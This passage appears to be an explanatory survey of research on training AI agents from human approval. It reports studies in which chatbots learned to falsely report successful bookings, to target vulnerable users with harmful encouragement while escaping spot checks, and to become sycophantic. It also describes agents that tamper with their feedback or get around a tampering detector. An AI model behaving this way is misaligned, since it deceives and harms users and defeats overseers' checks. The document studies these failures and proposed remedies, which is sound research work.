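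Dandekar and colleagues argue that people should judge each action by what the agent will be able to do after training, not as if a perfect agent would carry on from there. In a simulated grid with a cliff, an agent that moved at random half the time had an average return of −7.4 with simulated labels based on the correct rate of random moves, and −8.5 with labels based on no random moves. But when 10% of moves were random, the agent did better with labels based on no random moves (3.1) than with labels based on the correct rate (1.5).

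The agent may also know something about its proposal that the person doesn't. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot that proposes a fast grasp from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, but the operator can't see this. To her, the grasp is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let the robot proceed. Asking her carries a penalty of 100. Since the robot expects her to say yes, it doesn't ask, and the stack will probably topple.

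The robot predicts her response correctly, but she would respond differently if she knew about the bracket. She would stop the robot if she thought the chance of a hazard was above 34%. If she knows that it asks only when it has found a hazard, she will intervene whenever it asks. This arrangement gains an average of 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per proposal, where 0.5 is the robot's prior probability that its operator has these values.

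If the robot asked before every grasp, her estimate would stay at 30% after a question, and she would still say yes. An approval prompt before every command has the same weakness. Tong also describes a coding agent whose proposed change to a login system would expose a hidden bug. The agent discovers the bug, but its non-technical boss sees nothing wrong. In the model, the agent can only ask or stay quiet, but a real coding agent could describe the bug.

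### Separating values from biases

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a learner that can already predict a person perfectly but doesn't know how rational she is. They describe the person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. The learner knows her policy π and looks for pairs that satisfy

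p(R) = π.

Every reward function belongs to some such pair, because some planner produces π for any reward. Suppose the user refuses every production edit. She might want to protect production and act sensibly on that wish. She might want production to break but always act against that wish. Or she might want nothing at all and refuse out of habit. All three explanations predict her refusals perfectly, and watching her in more situations won't necessarily rule any out.

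Scientists often choose the simplest of the theories that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and a reward, and argue that choosing the simplest pair doesn't help identify what a person wants. A program that reproduces the person's behaviour needs only a short addition to become a planner that ignores rewards. A different short addition gives a perfectly rational planner with a reward of 1 for whatever she does. A realistic account has to describe her wants and biases separately, so they expect it to be longer. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes very little code, so even the realistic account has an opposite that is about as simple. The argument is partly informal, since program length depends on the programming language.

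Whatever policy the learner follows, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the largest possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions" about rewards or planners, which it can't get from observation alone.

One reply is that modest assumptions may be enough, and data can test some of their consequences. Armstrong and Mindermann mention work that learns the planner by assuming that people are close to noisily rational, or by using supervised examples. Suppose the user tries to make a test pass in one short exercise and to make it fail on purpose in another, and the agent assumes that she wants what she says she wants in each. If she succeeds in both, her actions depend on what she wants and don't always work against it. Her mistakes in further exercises reveal some of her biases. If she plans the same way at work, the agent can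 use what it has learned to infer what she wants there.

This last assumption could easily be false if she takes more care in the exercises than at work, and poor predictions of her behaviour at work would count against it. Good predictions couldn't rule out a planner that is sensible in the exercises and perverse everywhere else. Most people would dismiss that possibility, but they would be relying on a judgement about what people are like. The theorem shows that values can't be learned from behaviour alone, but it doesn't show that the extra assumptions needed are large or controversial.

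### Agents that shape their own feedback

An agent that learns from approval can also learn to influence the person who gives it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chatbot to get positive ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and received an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give negative feedback when it mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to talk users out of the trip, or to carry on as if nothing had happened.

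In another setting, users discussed temptations such as drug use with a chatbot therapist. Most gave good ratings to sound advice, but some gave them to encouragement to give in. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to such encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background information and encourage harmful behaviour, while it treated everyone else normally. A more accurate feedback model would make this targeting easier by better predicting who rewards encouragement. The behaviour is also easy to miss. Even if the chatbot encourages harm in every conversation with that 2% of users, a random check of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of those conversations.

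Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harm but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using other AI models to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but they don't measure how often that happens with real users, because language models played all the users and the researchers chose settings where they expected problems.

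In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

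Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. The measures in such trials included thumbs-up ratings, so OpenAI had used similar feedback to train and test the model. A test of that kind is unlikely to reveal that the feedback itself is misleading. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. The update combined several changes, including some to memory and training data, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

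### Decoupled approval

One proposed remedy is decoupled approval, in which the agent learns from feedback on an action it chose independently of the one it takes. Suppose an honest edit deserves a rating of 5, while an edit that tampers with the rating system deserves 1 but adds 100 to whatever rating arrives next. An agent rated on the actions it takes receives 5 for the honest edit and 101 for tampering. If a decoupled agent tampers 10% of the time, the bonus adds an average of 10 to the ratings of both edits. The averages are then 15 and 11, so the agent still learns to prefer the honest edit.

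Decoupled approval works if tampering adds the same amount to every rating, whichever action the agent asks about. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* proves that one version of the method then converges to the actions with the highest true approval. Its experiments placed agents in a 3D world where they collected apples and could change their recorded feedback by moving blocks.

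| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with rewards it can't tamper with | 6% | 14.8 |

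Most of the improvement came from using approval to judge each action on its long-term merits, so the agent had no reason to set up later chances to tamper. Decoupling reduced tampering further. The agent with the penalty learned to get around the detector.

The approval came from a neural network trained on the true rewards, and the agents used roughly 100 million steps. Human approvers would be slower and less accurate, and would have to judge actions that the agent didn't take. The assumption about tampering also fails if an action raises only its own ratings, for example by persuading the user that this kind of edit is good.

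Decoupling doesn't help with the backup scripts either. The method assumes that approval is accurate, and the user will approve the silent script whether or not the agent has just run it.

### Feedback in hindsight

Another remedy is to ask for feedback after the person has seen the consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the adviser can influence that prediction. Waiting for real outcomes may be slow or harmful, so their method simulates them. A simulated user acts on a chatbot's advice, a separate process generates the outcome, and the evaluator sees that outcome before giving feedback. The simulation may contain errors, but as long as it doesn't depend on what the chatbot said, the chatbot can't get better feedback by making the outcome sound better than it will be.

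They trained one shopping chatbot on immediate feedback and another on hindsight feedback, using a language model as the evaluator for both. They then tested the chatbots with 200 people, who had to find a product that met a given requirement. Participants rated the service, learned whether anything they had bought met the requirement, and rated the service again. True utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

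| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A perfect model of immediate ratings would have scored the two chatbots almost equally, although one left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. That chatbot's immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility.

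The participants weren't spending their own money on these products, and a single fact determined whether a purchase had worked out. Liang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that develop over many stages. A simulation also has to include the consequences that matter. If it leaves out the possibility that the silent backup script fails, it will show the user a working backup.

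The ranking reverses if the user instead rates each script after someone has tried to restore the files. Every backup from the script that reports errors works, because she has run the failed ones by hand. If she approves 90% of working backups and 10% of failed ones, that script now gets 90% approval and the silent one gets 70%. A restore test can reveal failed backups, but code with a security hole that nobody discovers will keep its good rating.
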